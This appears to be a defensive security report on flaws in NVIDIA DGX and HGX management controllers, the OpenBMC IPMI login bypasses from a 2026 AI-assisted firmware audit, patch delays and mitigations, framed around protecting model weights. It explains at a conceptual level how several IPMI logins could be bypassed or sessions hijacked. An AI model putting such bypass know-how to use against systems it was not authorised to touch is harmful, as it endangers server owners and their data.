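Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes another VBIOS flaw, published on September 4, 2025, that affects Hopper up to version 1.7.1 and Blackwell up to 1.2.0. Hopper owners who had installed version 1.6.0 therefore had to update again. A faulty VBIOS configuration could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access and cause a denial of service. NVIDIA scored the flaw only 4.2 because it considered the attack difficult and the damage limited. NVIDIA's scoring doesn't list administrator rights as a requirement, so a tenant with an ordinary account on the host could plausibly attempt the attack.

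This flaw is in the same debug category as the two HMC flaws, and NVIDIA marked its scope as changed. Twelve days later, NVIDIA published CVE-2025-23337 with scope unchanged. A general change in NVIDIA's practice during 2025 therefore doesn't explain why it treated the two HMC flaws differently.

The third lesser flaw, CVE-2025-33242, is in a microcontroller for the B300's ConnectX-8 (CX8) network adapter. According to GCVE (2026), an attacker could change unsupported "registries" and put the device in a bad state, causing a denial of service or data tampering. NVIDIA published the flaw on March 24, 2026. It affects versions up to 1.0, and Vulners lists version 1.4 as the fix. NVIDIA rated the attack as difficult and requiring high privileges, but did not specify whether an attacker needs them on the host or on a management controller. If NVIDIA meant the host, a tenant who rents a whole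 server and has root access might have the required privileges.

Such a tenant is also the most likely to reach the HMC, because the host has internal links to the BMC. On the DGX H100 and H200, a provider can restrict this route with a setting added in version 24.01.05 of the BMC firmware. The setting can allow all IPMI commands from the host, allow only some, or hide IPMI from the host. A tenant who shares a server and works in a virtual machine would normally have to break out of the virtual machine first.

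### The rest of 2026

NVIDIA appears to have published no further HMC bulletin between April and early December 2026, although stack.watch counted 418 flaws in the company's products by mid-November, compared with 174 in all of 2025. An HMC flaw would be easy to overlook among so many, particularly if NVIDIA listed it under another product name.

The closest later disclosure concerned the switches in GB300 racks. In August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) listed flaws in NVOS, NVIDIA's switch operating system. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) listed NVOS for the GB300 among the affected products. NVOS runs on the rack's switch trays, so owners have to update it separately from the HMC. The GB200's HMC firmware probably derives from OpenBMC, and a flaw in that shared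 code could affect the controller even if no NVIDIA bulletin had "HMC" in its title.

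## Flaws in OpenBMC and NVIDIA's fleet management software, 2026

On September 15, 2026, the security company runZero disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI logins. NVIDIA bases the BMC firmware of its GB200 racks on OpenBMC, so the flaws could affect DGX systems, but a machine that uses OpenBMC code is not necessarily vulnerable. A week later, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws, including one that scored 9.8, in NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, software that manages many servers at once.

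### How AI models searched the firmware

"Lights Out", a study by runZero's chief executive, HD Moore, identified the OpenBMC flaws. Moore presented it in August 2026 at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. The study covered 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. AI models did much of the searching for flaws, between July 1 and August 2.

The first step was to extract the programs from the firmware. According to Moore, standard tools produced a complete file system for 33 of the 40 vendors, without any secret keys. A decompiler then turned the programs' machine instructions into approximate source code, and AI models searched that code for mistakes. On each pass, the models recorded possible flaws as leads and tried to refute them. Moore tested the surviving leads on physical servers or in an emulator, which imitates the controller's hardware.

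Moore gave several models the same code, reasoning that a mistaken lead was less likely to come from all of them. In one comparison, he gave eight models an IPMI module from HPE's iLO 4 controller and checked twelve suspected weaknesses against the code line by line. Six of the twelve appeared in all eight models' reports. Only one model reported that the controller did not tie a session to the network address that had opened it. Moore later listed that weakness among the conditions for injecting commands into someone else's session, so keeping only the leads that every model reported would have discarded a useful one.

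The models processed 38 billion tokens, the word fragments they read and write. This total overstates the effort, because the models wrote only 161 million tokens, about 0.4%, and most of the rest was earlier material that they read again. They used half of the tokens to measure devices across the internet and in corporate networks. They used 5% on unpacking and analysis, which produced the leads, and 14% on testing those leads by reproducing flaws and running emulators.

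### Sorting real flaws from false leads

The firmware audits produced 620 leads. Moore set 210 aside before detailed review because they concerned default passwords, shared encryption keys or flaws that were already public, or because he had already promoted them to findings. Two days later, he was tracking 313 leads, 273 of which were still blocked and so neither confirmed nor refuted. The study ended with 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. Moore made these counts separately, so subtracting one from another does not give the number of false leads.

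Experiments ruled out most of the false leads, and the study kept 396 write-ups of leads that failed. For example, a controller's web session numbers looked predictable until Moore found that the program took them from a hardware source of randomness. An email function also seemed to let an attacker inject text, but a filter later in the program made the text harmless.

Moore gives five examples of false leads, of which three became draft advisories and two reached a vendor, with caveats. A draft advisory from the study is therefore weaker evidence than a working demonstration. The tools could also fail without warning. According to Moore, the decompiler ran out of memory in 14 of 24 runs but still reported success.

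The search turned up at least one flaw that was already public, a way to gain full control of Lenovo's XCC2 controller (todb, 2026, *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story*). Rediscovering a known flaw is modest evidence that the method finds real ones.

Moore rated nine of the 123 findings critical and 14 high. Most require a valid login. Not all are BMC flaws, because the 31 vendors include Lantronix and Eaton, which sell other remote management equipment such as serial consoles and power units. NVIDIA is not among the eight vendors with the most findings. The eighth, ASRock Rack, has five, so NVIDIA has at most five under its own name.

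### How an IPMI session could open without a valid password

An IPMI login has three steps. The client opens a session and agrees with the BMC on how to authenticate and encrypt it, then sends a username, and finally sends a code proving it knows the password. The BMC should check that the steps arrive in order and concern the same account, and that the code matches that account's password.

Moore found different gaps in different makers' firmware:

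| What the BMC should ensure | What went wrong | Firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides agreed on a real authentication method | A mislabelled request could set the method to "none" | HPE iLO |
| The username came before the final proof | The BMC accepted the proof without a username step | Supermicro |
| The session stays with the account that opened it | A second username step moved a live session to another account | OpenBMC |
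| The session's role stays within the account's limit | A reserved role value bypassed the limit | Supermicro |
| The final proof matches the account's password | The BMC checked the proof against a default key | OpenBMC, and one Supermicro login mode |

The flaw in the second row is the clearest case of steps done in the wrong order, and Moore attributes it to Supermicro. The two related flaws in the third and fifth rows are in OpenBMC.

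The default key offers a more direct way to log in. OpenBMC apparently gives each new user record a key, which the account's real password should replace. If the BMC uses the leftover key to check the final proof, an attacker who can work out that key can log in without the password. Moore describes the key as a constant that ships in the firmware, but his scanner also has an optional OpenBMC test that tries candidate values and can take an hour or more per machine. An attack may therefore take longer than it would with a single known key, though an hour's delay gives little protection on an unmonitored network.

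The other OpenBMC flaw lets an attacker attach a live session to a different account, such as an administrator's. Moore classes this as privilege escalation and notes that it requires bypassing the protection of IPMI traffic. He found such a bypass in three codebases, whose makers he does not name. After login, the BMC verified and decrypted a packet only if the packet was labeled as protected. If the sender omitted the label, the BMC still carried out the command, even though both sides had agreed on encryption.

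### CVE numbers, scores and fixes for OpenBMC

Moore lists the study's CVE numbers by type of mistake but doesn't name the firmware for most of them. CVE-2026-16140 and CVE-2026-16141 concern sessions that an attacker can reassign, which fits the OpenBMC flaw in the third row. CVE-2026-65219 covers a final check that uses uninitialised key data. This could be OpenBMC's default key flaw or Supermicro's out-of-order login, which fit the description about equally well.

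If runZero was using the CVSS scale, its "critical" label implies a score of at least 9.0. The closest precedent scored 10. Intruder's *CVE-2021-39296* describes that flaw, which let an attacker skip the IPMI login in OpenBMC 2.9 and take full control of the system. The score reflects an attack over the network that needs no account, a changed scope, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

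Google's researchers found the 2021 flaw, and OpenBMC's developers fixed it in five code changes that Moore says are still in place. The new flaws affect the same login process. Either the 2021 fix did not prompt anyone to check the whole process, or later changes introduced new mistakes.

Moore's scanner tests whether an OpenBMC machine has the patch for the default key flaw, so a patch evidently existed or was expected by August. But as with AMI's code, a patch reaches a server only after the firmware's supplier releases it and the owner installs it.

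Moore counts the 2021 flaw as the only IPMI protocol-layer flaw published between 2013 and his study. That count looks slightly low, because CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published vendors' statements in 2024 on predictable IPMI session numbers, a problem Moore also reports. Even so, researchers had paid little attention to the protocol for more than a decade.

### Whether DGX and HGX controllers have the flaws

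Moore names NVIDIA, Supermicro, Dell and H3C among the companies that use OpenBMC. runZero's list of eight affected firmware families and equipment makers includes OpenBMC and AMI MegaRAC, the two families that NVIDIA has used, but no NVIDIA product.

The GB200 is the DGX system most likely to have the OpenBMC flaws. For its BMC to be open to attack, three things would have to be true:

- NVIDIA's firmware includes OpenBMC's program for IPMI over the network.
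- The version that NVIDIA shipped contains the flaws.
- IPMI over the network is on.

The public source code and NVIDIA's paper on the GB200 firmware show that the firmware derives from OpenBMC, but not whether NVIDIA left out the program, changed it or turned it off. The same uncertainty applies to the GB300, whose firmware probably comes from the GB200's.

An owner can check the third condition by testing whether the BMC responds to IPMI requests on port 623. If the port is closed, an attacker cannot use either flaw from the network, whatever code is on the BMC. To check the other two conditions, the owner needs information from NVIDIA or a test designed for the flaws. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that runZero released an open-source scanner, OOBscan, alongside the findings, and that it checks for both OpenBMC flaws.

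The HMC on the GPU board is a less likely target, even when its firmware is also based on OpenBMC. Administrators normally reach it through the BMC, so an intruder on the management network should not be able to send it an IPMI login request directly.

The DGX B300 does accept IPMI, but its BMC probably runs AMI firmware, so the OpenBMC flaws are unlikely to apply to it. One of Moore's findings is that AMI included a private key in public firmware. The key belongs to the authority that issues certificates for Redfish logins, so anyone who extracts it could create certificates that a BMC would trust. Moore marks this as a known flaw and does not link it to any DGX.

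An HGX server's exposure depends on the company that built it. Dell's server with the HGX H100 board uses iDRAC, which is on runZero's list. The list covers whole product lines, so it does not show that this server or its firmware version has a flaw.

### BlueField-3

The evidence on BlueField-3 more directly concerns NVIDIA's own products. BlueField-3 is a network card with its own processors, operating system and BMC, and NVIDIA puts BlueField cards in some DGX systems. Moore includes BlueField-3 as a row in his charts of how far an attacker could get, from a first session without a password to running code on the host. The charts also mark steps that are partial, conditional or not established, so a row alone does not show that every step worked.

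Moore's BlueField-3 result probably came from emulation or from reading the firmware, not from a physical card. He tested nine physical servers from two vendors, and he describes hardware results for HPE and Supermicro, which would account for both vendors. The result is good reason to examine the card, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstration on hardware.

NVIDIA's *Change Log History* for the BlueField BMC confirms that the controller runs OpenBMC and accepts IPMI commands, but doesn't specify whether IPMI over the network is on by default. Version 24.10 added an option to turn off the IPMI channel between the card's main processors and its BMC. The channel is on by default, and turning it off helps against an intruder who already controls the card's operating system but would not stop a login from the network.

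NVIDIA has also made the BlueField BMC harder to exploit in general. In version 25.04, it removed several Linux features that attackers use to gain higher privileges and made the memory layout less predictable. Version 25.10 requires a valid signature on every module that the Linux kernel loads. These measures can limit what an intruder does after exploiting a memory error, but they don't fix a login program that accepts the wrong proof of identity. The newest release in the log, 26.04, came out before runZero's September disclosure and lists only new temperature thresholds.

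### NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller

NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller (NICo) automates the life cycle of bare-metal servers, physical machines that a customer uses whole instead of sharing them through virtual machines. On September 22, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in NICo. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists one as critical, five as high and eight as medium. The flaws affect NICo for Linux up to version 1.9, and NVIDIA fixed them in 2.0.

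The critical flaw, CVE-2026-65113, is a set of hard-coded credentials, as was CVE-2020-11483, the worst of the flaws that outside researchers found in DGX controllers in 2020. Both flaws score 9.8. An attacker with the 2020 credentials had to reach each BMC and log in to it separately. NICo is a central program, so one login there could have much wider effects.

Management software prepares a server through its BMC, so it normally stores a password or another credential for every BMC it manages, and NICo presumably does too. If so, an intruder who took control of NICo could use those credentials on each server without needing a flaw in any BMC.

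Security NEXT does not link the hard-coded credentials to BMC passwords. The credentials may give access to all of NICo, or only to one component such as a database. The CVSS score of 9.8 implies that an attacker needs no account and could seriously damage NICo itself. The score probably doesn't account for damage to the servers NICo manages, since the same ratings with scope set to "changed" would give 10.

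An isolated management network gives less protection against this flaw than against a flaw in a BMC. The management software has to be on that network or have a route into it, and it also has to accept requests for servers from people and programs. An intruder who takes over the software can therefore send commands from a machine that the firewall already allows through.

Management software can pass its access to a BMC on to its users. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes such a flaw, CVE-2026-54423, in Ironic, a competing open-source manager for bare-metal servers. A user with an account and permission to deploy a server could add a step that sent raw IPMI commands to that server's BMC. The user needed no BMC password, because Ironic could already log in. The advisory describes this for the server that the user was deploying, but an attacker who controlled the management software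 itself could do the same to every server it manages.

Three of NICo's high-rated flaws also weaken its access controls. CVE-2026-65114 leaves a critical function without authentication, CVE-2026-65121 is a fault in the authentication process, and CVE-2026-65128 lets an attacker inject commands into a database query. Security NEXT also mentions operating system command injection and improper certificate checking, which by elimination are probably CVE-2026-65118 and CVE-2026-65130. The certificate flaw could let an attacker impersonate a service that NICo connects to, though the report doesn't specify which one.

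Upgrading to version 2.0 removes the flaws, but an intruder would still have any data copied before the upgrade. An owner who finds signs of a break-in on an older version should also change the BMC passwords that NICo held and look for unfamiliar BMC accounts.

### Open and closed firmware

OpenBMC's main security advantage is that anyone can examine its source code. Google's researchers reported a flaw in OpenBMC in 2021, and Moore thanks the security specialist Gadi Evron for working with him on an OpenBMC audit. But public code helps only if someone studies the right part, and the login flaws remained until 2026.

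Serious mistakes can last much longer in firmware that many companies share. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the two companies' AI models independently found a critical flaw that can bypass Secure Boot. If two groups found it separately, an attacker with a similar model might also have found it.

AI has also reduced the protection that closed code offers. Moore read closed firmware from dozens of vendors in about a month, and unpacking and analysis took a small part of the effort. Even before AI models could do much of this work, NVIDIA's own team found 18 flaws in AMI's firmware without the source code. A determined attacker could read most of the closed firmware in Moore's study, but some older Huawei controllers keep the key to their encrypted firmware in a secure chip, and Moore found no way to read that firmware without the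 hardware.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for customers who want to check a supplier's claims. In CERT/CC's 2024 record, Microsoft stated that its firmware was built on AMI's and was not vulnerable to CVE-2024-3411 because AMI's was not. For another flaw, CVE-2023-28863, Microsoft planned to use AMI's patch. Both answers may have been correct, but a customer without the source code had little way to confirm them.

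One flaw can affect many products whether the firmware is closed or open source. AMI's closed code put the same login flaw into servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock Rack and Lenovo. The two kinds of firmware differ more in how fixes spread. AMI knows which companies buy its firmware and can send them a patch before it discloses the flaw. OpenBMC's developers cannot know everyone who uses their code, and attackers can use a public patch to find the flaw before server makers have released an update.

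IBM, which also builds on OpenBMC, disclosed three flaws in 2026 that show why owners need information from their own supplier:

| CVE | What an attacker needs | Possible effect | Score | Affected IBM firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-7254 | Network access, no account | Denial of service | 5.3 | FW1110.00 to FW1110.11 |
| CVE-2026-7868 | A read-only account | Administrator rights | 6.5 | FW1060.00 to FW1060.71, FW1110.00 to FW1110.20 |
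| CVE-2026-18849 | An administrator account | Code execution through the update process | 6.8 | FW1060.00 to FW1060.80 |

IBM fixed the first flaw in FW1110.20, which still had the second. IBM's bulletin on CVE-2026-7868 lists FW1110.30 as the fix for Power11 servers. The score of 6.5 for that flaw is probably too low, because IBM counted only an effect on integrity, although an administrator can also read data and switch the server off. If all three impacts were rated high, the score would be 8.8. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) lists the third flaw and advises owners to install firmware images only from trusted sources.

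IBM calls the affected product "OPENBMC" but uses its own version numbers. An NVIDIA customer cannot tell from these numbers whether the flaws are in code that NVIDIA shares or in IBM's additions. NVIDIA's version names, such as GB200Nvl-25.08-9, also do not show which revision of OpenBMC the firmware contains.

NVIDIA's move towards developing in the shared OpenBMC code should make fixes easier to adopt, since its engineers will have fewer private changes to reconcile with each patch. Open firmware is probably better for its customers if NVIDIA also publishes the OpenBMC revision behind each release and ships patches quickly. If it doesn't publish the revision, customers take on the risks of shared code but can't use the public source to check their own machines.

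## How fixes reach running machines

A fix to AMI's or OpenBMC's code protects a DGX only after NVIDIA builds it into that model's firmware and the owner installs it. Owners of some models waited more than a year for fixes that NVIDIA had already released for other models, while descriptions of the flaws were public.

### From the code supplier to a firmware package

NVIDIA has to build a MegaRAC fix from AMI into each model's firmware separately, because the DGX-2, DGX A100 and DGX Station A100 each have their own BMC versions and packages. When NVIDIA's own team finds a flaw, it can start fixing the DGX firmware without waiting for AMI. Customers download the package from NVIDIA's Enterprise Support Portal.

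A security bulletin lists the flaws and the fixed version, but the package is often older than the bulletin. File names in NVIDIA's *DGX Firmware Update Container Version 23.3.1* and NVIDIA's *DGX Station A100 Firmware Update Container Version 24.1.1* contain dates, as do those of two other packages:

| Package | Date in file name | Bulletin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1, 20.10.2 | October 5, 2020 | October 28, 2020 | 23 days |
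| DGX Station A100, 23.3.1 | March 6, 2023 | March 23, 2023 | 17 days |
| DGX A100, 23.12.1 | November 22, 2023 | Probably January 11, 2024 | 50 days |
| DGX Station A100, 24.1.1 | January 10, 2024 | February 8, 2024 | 29 days |

The dates probably show when NVIDIA built the packages, and customers may have received them later. The third match is an inference. NVIDIA's notes for that package refer to a December 2023 bulletin, but the company's next DGX bulletin was dated January 11. The notes also mention better security for the remote console, and the three critical flaws in the January bulletin were in the A100's remote console.

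Owners who install every new package promptly can be protected before a flaw is public. In March 2023, for example, NVIDIA disclosed two BIOS flaws in the DGX A100 that it had already fixed in the December 2022 package, according to Vulners' copy of the bulletin. But anyone who obtains a package before the disclosure can compare it with the previous one and look for the flaws in what changed.

Recent DGX B200 packages are numbered 25.09.1, 25.12.1, 26.03.1 and 26.07.1, which suggests a release every three or four months. A fix that misses one release may have to wait for the next.

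### Installing from the host or through the BMC

On the DGX A100, an administrator runs NVIDIA's update program on the host. NVIDIA says to first stop all GPU activity and several services, including the one that lets Kubernetes schedule jobs on the server. A heavy workload can disrupt the update and leave a component unusable. The program installs only the versions in the package that are newer than those already installed. A reboot or a full power cycle may then be required, and some components may need a second update.

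The A100's BMC holds two copies of its firmware, one active and one backup. The update program writes the new version over the backup, which then becomes the active copy. The old version, with its flaws, stays on the BMC as the backup until the administrator updates it with a separate command. If the BMC started from that old version, it would be vulnerable again.

On the DGX H100, H200 and B200, administrators can use nvfwupd, a command-line tool that sends firmware packages to the BMC over the management network. It requires the BMC's address, username and password, and can show which components are out of date before updating them. According to *Version 25.12.1*, NVIDIA's release notes for a DGX B200 package, nvfwupd can also update some firmware directly on the host. On the H100 and H200, BMC version 24.07.12 added the option to update firmware through the BMC's web page.

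To update a fleet, an administrator can give nvfwupd a file with the addresses and login details of many BMCs. An intruder who copied that file could log in to every BMC listed in it. Since version 2.0.1, the tool has hidden addresses and login details in its logs by default, so logs from earlier versions may need the same protection as the file.

### What an update costs a training cluster

A full update of a DGX B200 takes more than an hour. The times below are for updates from the previous package and come from the December 2025 notes and versions 26.03.1 and 26.07.1 of NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide*.

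| Package | Motherboard tray, one component at a time | Motherboard tray, in parallel | GPU tray, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.12.1 | 85 minutes | 35 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 26.03.1 | 85 minutes | 63 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 26.07.1 | 85 minutes | 69 minutes | 11 minutes |

Updating the BMC alone takes almost 25 minutes with the July 2026 package. On the DGX A100, it took 31 of the 38 minutes needed for the December 2023 update.

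For a cluster of 128 DGX B200 servers, which have 1,024 GPUs, the July update would cost:

Update time = 68.6 + 10.8 = 79.4 minutes

Lost GPU time = 1,024 × 79.4 / 60 = about 1,355 GPU-hours

This assumes that the GPUs are idle throughout and the trays are updated one after the other. It leaves out the time to stop jobs, restart servers and deal with failed updates. Updating only the BMC would lose about 420 GPU-hours on the same assumption, and perhaps much less, since the BMC has its own processor and could in principle restart while the host keeps working. However, *DGX H100 / H200 펌웨어 업데이트 정리* (만두개, 2026), a Korean blog post based on NVIDIA's guide, lists ending the server's workload among the preparations for an update.

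Updating one server at a time would lose the same total GPU time but take about a week. That suits a cluster running many small jobs. A large training job usually needs all its servers at once, so removing one can stop the whole job unless a spare takes its place. The job then resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, and repeats any work done since. Owners therefore have good reason to wait for planned maintenance to install BMC fixes.

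Downgrading can also be awkward. On the DGX B300, NVIDIA requires administrators to clear the BMC's Redis database through IPMI after every downgrade, because the database formats are incompatible. An owner who has turned IPMI off for security may have to turn it back on to do this.

### The extra step for HGX servers

A fix for an HGX server's BMC goes from the firmware supplier to the server's maker without passing through NVIDIA. A fix for the GPU board comes from NVIDIA, but the server's maker may test it with its own motherboard and BMC before recommending it to customers.

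Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes a flaw in the management controller on AMD's MI300X, a competing GPU board. A corrected GPU firmware bundle already existed, but Supermicro was still testing and validating the affected products when it wrote the notice. HGX owners can expect a similar wait, although its length will depend on the server maker.

NVIDIA's September 2025 bulletin on the HMC, as summarised by Vulners, directs users of both DGX and HGX systems to its Developer Tools page for the update. An HGX owner could therefore see NVIDIA's fix before the server's maker has approved it, and would have to choose between waiting for approval and installing a firmware combination the maker may not have tested.

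### Delays between models

Each delay in the table starts on the day the flaws became public, or with NVIDIA's first fix if it came out at the same time. The true delay may be longer where only a package's file date is known.

| Flaws | Starting date | System that waited | Fix | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-11487 | October 28, 2020 | DGX A100 | Listed December 1, 2020 | 34 days |
| Seven of the CVE-2022-422xx BMC flaws | December 19, 2022 | DGX-2 | Listed March 23, 2023 | 94 days |
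| Fourteen of the same group | December 19, 2022 | DGX Station A100 | Listed February 8, 2024 | 416 days |
| Three AMI flaws, including CVE-2022-40259 | December 2022 | DGX Station A100 | Listed March 23, 2023 | 3 to 4 months |
| The same three | December 2022 | DGX A100 | Probably June 30, 2023 | 6 to 7 months |
| CVE-2022-26872 and CVE-2022-40258 | January 2023 | DGX Station A100 | Package dated January 10, 2024 | About a year |
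| CVE-2023-34329, the first AMI login flaw | July 20, 2023 | DGX A100 | Package dated November 22, 2023 | At least 125 days |
| The same flaw | July 20, 2023 | DGX Station A100 | Package dated January 10, 2024 | At least 174 days |
| CVE-2024-54085, the second AMI login flaw | March 11, 2025 | Gigabyte servers | Advisory dated April 25, 2025 | 45 days |

The longest delay was for the BMC flaws that NVIDIA's own team found. NVIDIA fixed them on the DGX A100 in version 00.19.07, in December 2022. The bulletin announcing that fix, as copied by Vulners, listed only a BIOS fix for the DGX Station A100 and did not warn that its BMC had any of these flaws. AhnLab lists every Station BMC version before 2.09.00 as affected. Version 2.09.00 was in the package dated January 10, 2024, so Station customers waited at least 387 days.

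NVIDIA had chances to release the fixes sooner. Its change log for the Station lists two BMC versions between those dates: 2.01.00, from March 2023, and 2.01.01, which changed how the coolant pump was controlled. According to AhnLab's list of affected versions, neither contained these fixes. NVIDIA may not have known that the Station was vulnerable, or it may have given the workstation a lower priority than the servers.

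Vulnerability databases might not have warned the Station's owners either. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-42271* (2023) lists one of the flaws as published on January 11, 2023, more than three weeks after the bulletin. The entry was last modified a week later and lists only the DGX A100 as affected.

The AMI login flaw shows how a fix can be delayed when it starts with a supplier. In July 2023, Version 2's *How to find MegaRAC BMCs* (2023) listed NVIDIA among the manufacturers whose products contain AMI's MegaRAC firmware. So DGX A100 owners had reason to suspect that their servers were vulnerable at least four months before they could install a fix.

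Some flaws in third-party components took even longer to fix. A B300 GPU board update, version 1.5.00, fixed three flaws with CVE numbers from 2019 and 2021. The DGX A100's December 2023 package fixed two BIOS flaws with numbers from 2014. These numbers do not give an exact delay, because the year in a CVE number shows when someone reserved the number or made the flaw public, and the product may have come later. But NVIDIA shipped the B300, a recent system, with components that had flaws known for years.

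### How quickly owners install fixes

There is no good estimate of the last part of the delay, from a fix's release to its installation, on DGX and HGX servers. NVIDIA's bulletins and release notes do not report how many DGX owners have installed a fix, and Moore's 2026 study doesn't measure how quickly GPU operators patch their BMCs.

In March 2026, NVIDIA fixed a fault that could make a B200's GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous running. This is indirect evidence that some of these servers ran for at least two months without a restart, and so without receiving updates that needed one.

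Moore recorded the firmware on 694 HPE servers whose BMCs still had their factory passwords. Only 269 (39%) ran the last version that HPE released for iLO 4, the controller in nearly all of these machines. This group is probably less well maintained than average, since nobody had changed the passwords. Installing updates is also not enough, because the 269 machines with the latest firmware still had passwords that an attacker might recover.

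### How complete the bulletins are

Owners who follow only NVIDIA's bulletins will miss some security fixes. The DGX B300 release notes list a fix for CVE-2026-98432 in BMC version 01.02.08 but give no description or severity score. In early December 2026, a web search for the number found neither a bulletin nor a CVE record. NVIDIA or a supplier may have reserved the number without publishing the details, or the notes may contain a typo. Until a record appears, owners cannot judge how urgent the update is or whether other models have the same flaw.

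The July 2026 notes for the DGX B200 are even less specific. They mention security updates for the HGX B200 board in GPU tray version 1.5.10 but give no CVE number or bulletin name. The B300 notes have a similar entry for a GPU tray version also numbered 1.5.10, so the two updates may fix the same flaws. CVE-2025-33242, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) lists for the B300, is unlikely to be one of them because NVIDIA had already fixed it in version 1.4.

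The B200's HMC firmware had the same version number in the December 2025 and March 2026 packages, but the July package replaced it. The July package also replaced the firmware of the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips and the root of trust, so the security fixes could be in any of the four. If they are in the HMC, NVIDIA fixed flaws in that controller in 2026 without naming them in the release notes. For the older Hopper board, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists no GPU tray fixes.

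Other security changes have no CVE number. The December 2025 BMC update for the B200 included a newer version of OpenSSH, the program for encrypted remote logins. It also fixed flaws in how the bootloader handles squashfs, a compressed file system. The B300's BMC received a newer version of Redis "to improve security". A tool that matches CVE numbers with installed versions would not flag a server that lacked these changes.

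The bulletins have also contained errors about which models are affected. In December 2022, NVIDIA stated that the DGX Station A100 was not vulnerable to the AMI flaws it planned to fix on the DGX A100. Three months later, it released a Station update for three AMI flaws. An owner who relied on the first statement would have had no reason to restrict access to the BMC in the meantime.

NVIDIA has made bulletins easier for software to read. According to its product security page, from October 1, 2026, NVIDIA will "only publish security bulletins on GitHub", in three formats: Markdown, CVE records and CSAF, a standard format for security notices. On the same page, NVIDIA also states that all bulletins will remain available on its website and that GitHub coverage will expand across its products over time. These statements conflict, so DGX owners should check both GitHub and the website until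 it is clear that GitHub covers their systems.

With machine-readable bulletins, an owner could automatically compare the listed versions with those installed. Since version 25.10.1 of the H100 and H200 package, nvfwupd has been able to collect installed versions from many servers at once. The comparison would still miss flaws that NVIDIA leaves out of its bulletins, and would repeat any mistake in them about which models are affected.

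### The management network and the host's own route

Given these delays, owners need protection before a fix arrives. NVIDIA recommends an isolated management network and a firewall for the BMC ports. An administrator who has to connect from elsewhere, for example because the server is in another company's data centre, should use a secure route such as a VPN.

On the DGX H100 and H200, NVIDIA has added several options that restrict the host's own route to the BMC, which a firewall does not cover, or limit what an intruder on the host can change:

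| Option | Added in | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IPMI visibility | BMC 24.01.05 | Allows all IPMI commands from the host, allows some, or hides IPMI |
| Redfish host interface | BMC 24.07.12 | Can block the operating system's direct path to the BMC while the BIOS keeps its own |
| KCS security | BIOS 1.01.03 | Helps secure the hardware channel that carries IPMI commands from the host |
| Host IPMI restriction | BIOS 1.05.03 | Restricts the host's IPMI access from the BIOS setup menu |
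| Protection of stored settings | BIOS 1.05.03 | Stops the operating system from changing BIOS settings while it runs |

The release notes do not give the defaults for these settings, so owners should check them. According to Moore, some companies that rent out whole servers already turn off the KCS channel.

The update method limits how far an owner can restrict the host's access to the BMC. NVIDIA's instructions for the DGX A100 include running IPMI commands on the host to power cycle the server after an update. Blocking access completely could interfere with this, so the owner may need to restore it during maintenance. Updating through the BMC, as nvfwupd does, avoids much of the problem because the package arrives over the management network.

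### Exposure on internal networks and the internet

Moore's 2026 measurements suggest that controllers inside company networks are about as easy to break into as those on the internet, once an attacker can reach them. He counted the devices an attacker could take over without being given a password, first through previously known flaws alone and then with runZero's new findings included.

| | Internal sample | Public internet |
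|---|---|---|
| Devices | 130,448 | 125,430 |
| No credential needed, known flaws only | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| No credential needed, with the new findings | 29.2% | 22.9% |

The gap in the last row may come entirely from how Moore counted. About 22% of the machines that answered his internet scan were decoys, which researchers and companies set up to attract attackers. Moore left them in the total, although his scanner did not test them for flaws. Without them, the internet figure would be:

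28,785 / (125,430 × 0.78) = 29.4%

The internal sample contained no decoys, so its 29.2% needs no such correction. The two rates are then almost the same.

In his DEF CON presentation of the same research, Moore gave somewhat different figures, with the rate rising from 12% to 30% for internal devices and from 8% to 21% for devices on the internet. These figures included default and weak passwords. The final rates in the two presentations are close, but the starting rates differ, so there is some doubt about how much of the exposure comes from the new flaws.

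Neither sample represents DGX owners. Moore describes the internal one as an anonymised sample from corporate inventories. It probably comes from runZero's customers, who may know their networks better than most companies do. He built the internet sample from Shodan and a scan for IPMI, and only about two-thirds of its devices were BMCs. He does not count NVIDIA machines separately in either sample, so the percentages don't directly measure how many DGX servers an attacker could enter.

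The figures also don't show how many internal BMCs were properly isolated. A scanner has to reach a controller to test it, but the scanner may have been on the management network, where it could reach controllers that an office computer couldn't.

These results still support NVIDIA's advice, because isolation reduces the number of people who can reach a vulnerable BMC. But if 29% of the controllers on a management network can be taken over without a password, an intruder who gets into one machine there will probably find others to take over. In a cluster of identical DGX servers, every controller could be vulnerable.

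Where the equipment allows it, Moore recommends giving each BMC its own virtual network instead of putting them all on one shared management network, so that an intruder on one BMC cannot connect directly to the next. He also advises turning off IPMI and using only Redfish, which would block the OpenBMC login flaws but would have left the two AMI login flaws open. runZero advises owners to limit access to trusted addresses and to monitor the management routes that remain. In a DGX cluster, the computers that run nvfwupd or other fleet software need the closest monitoring.

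## What a compromised controller would mean for model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for that training, and without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

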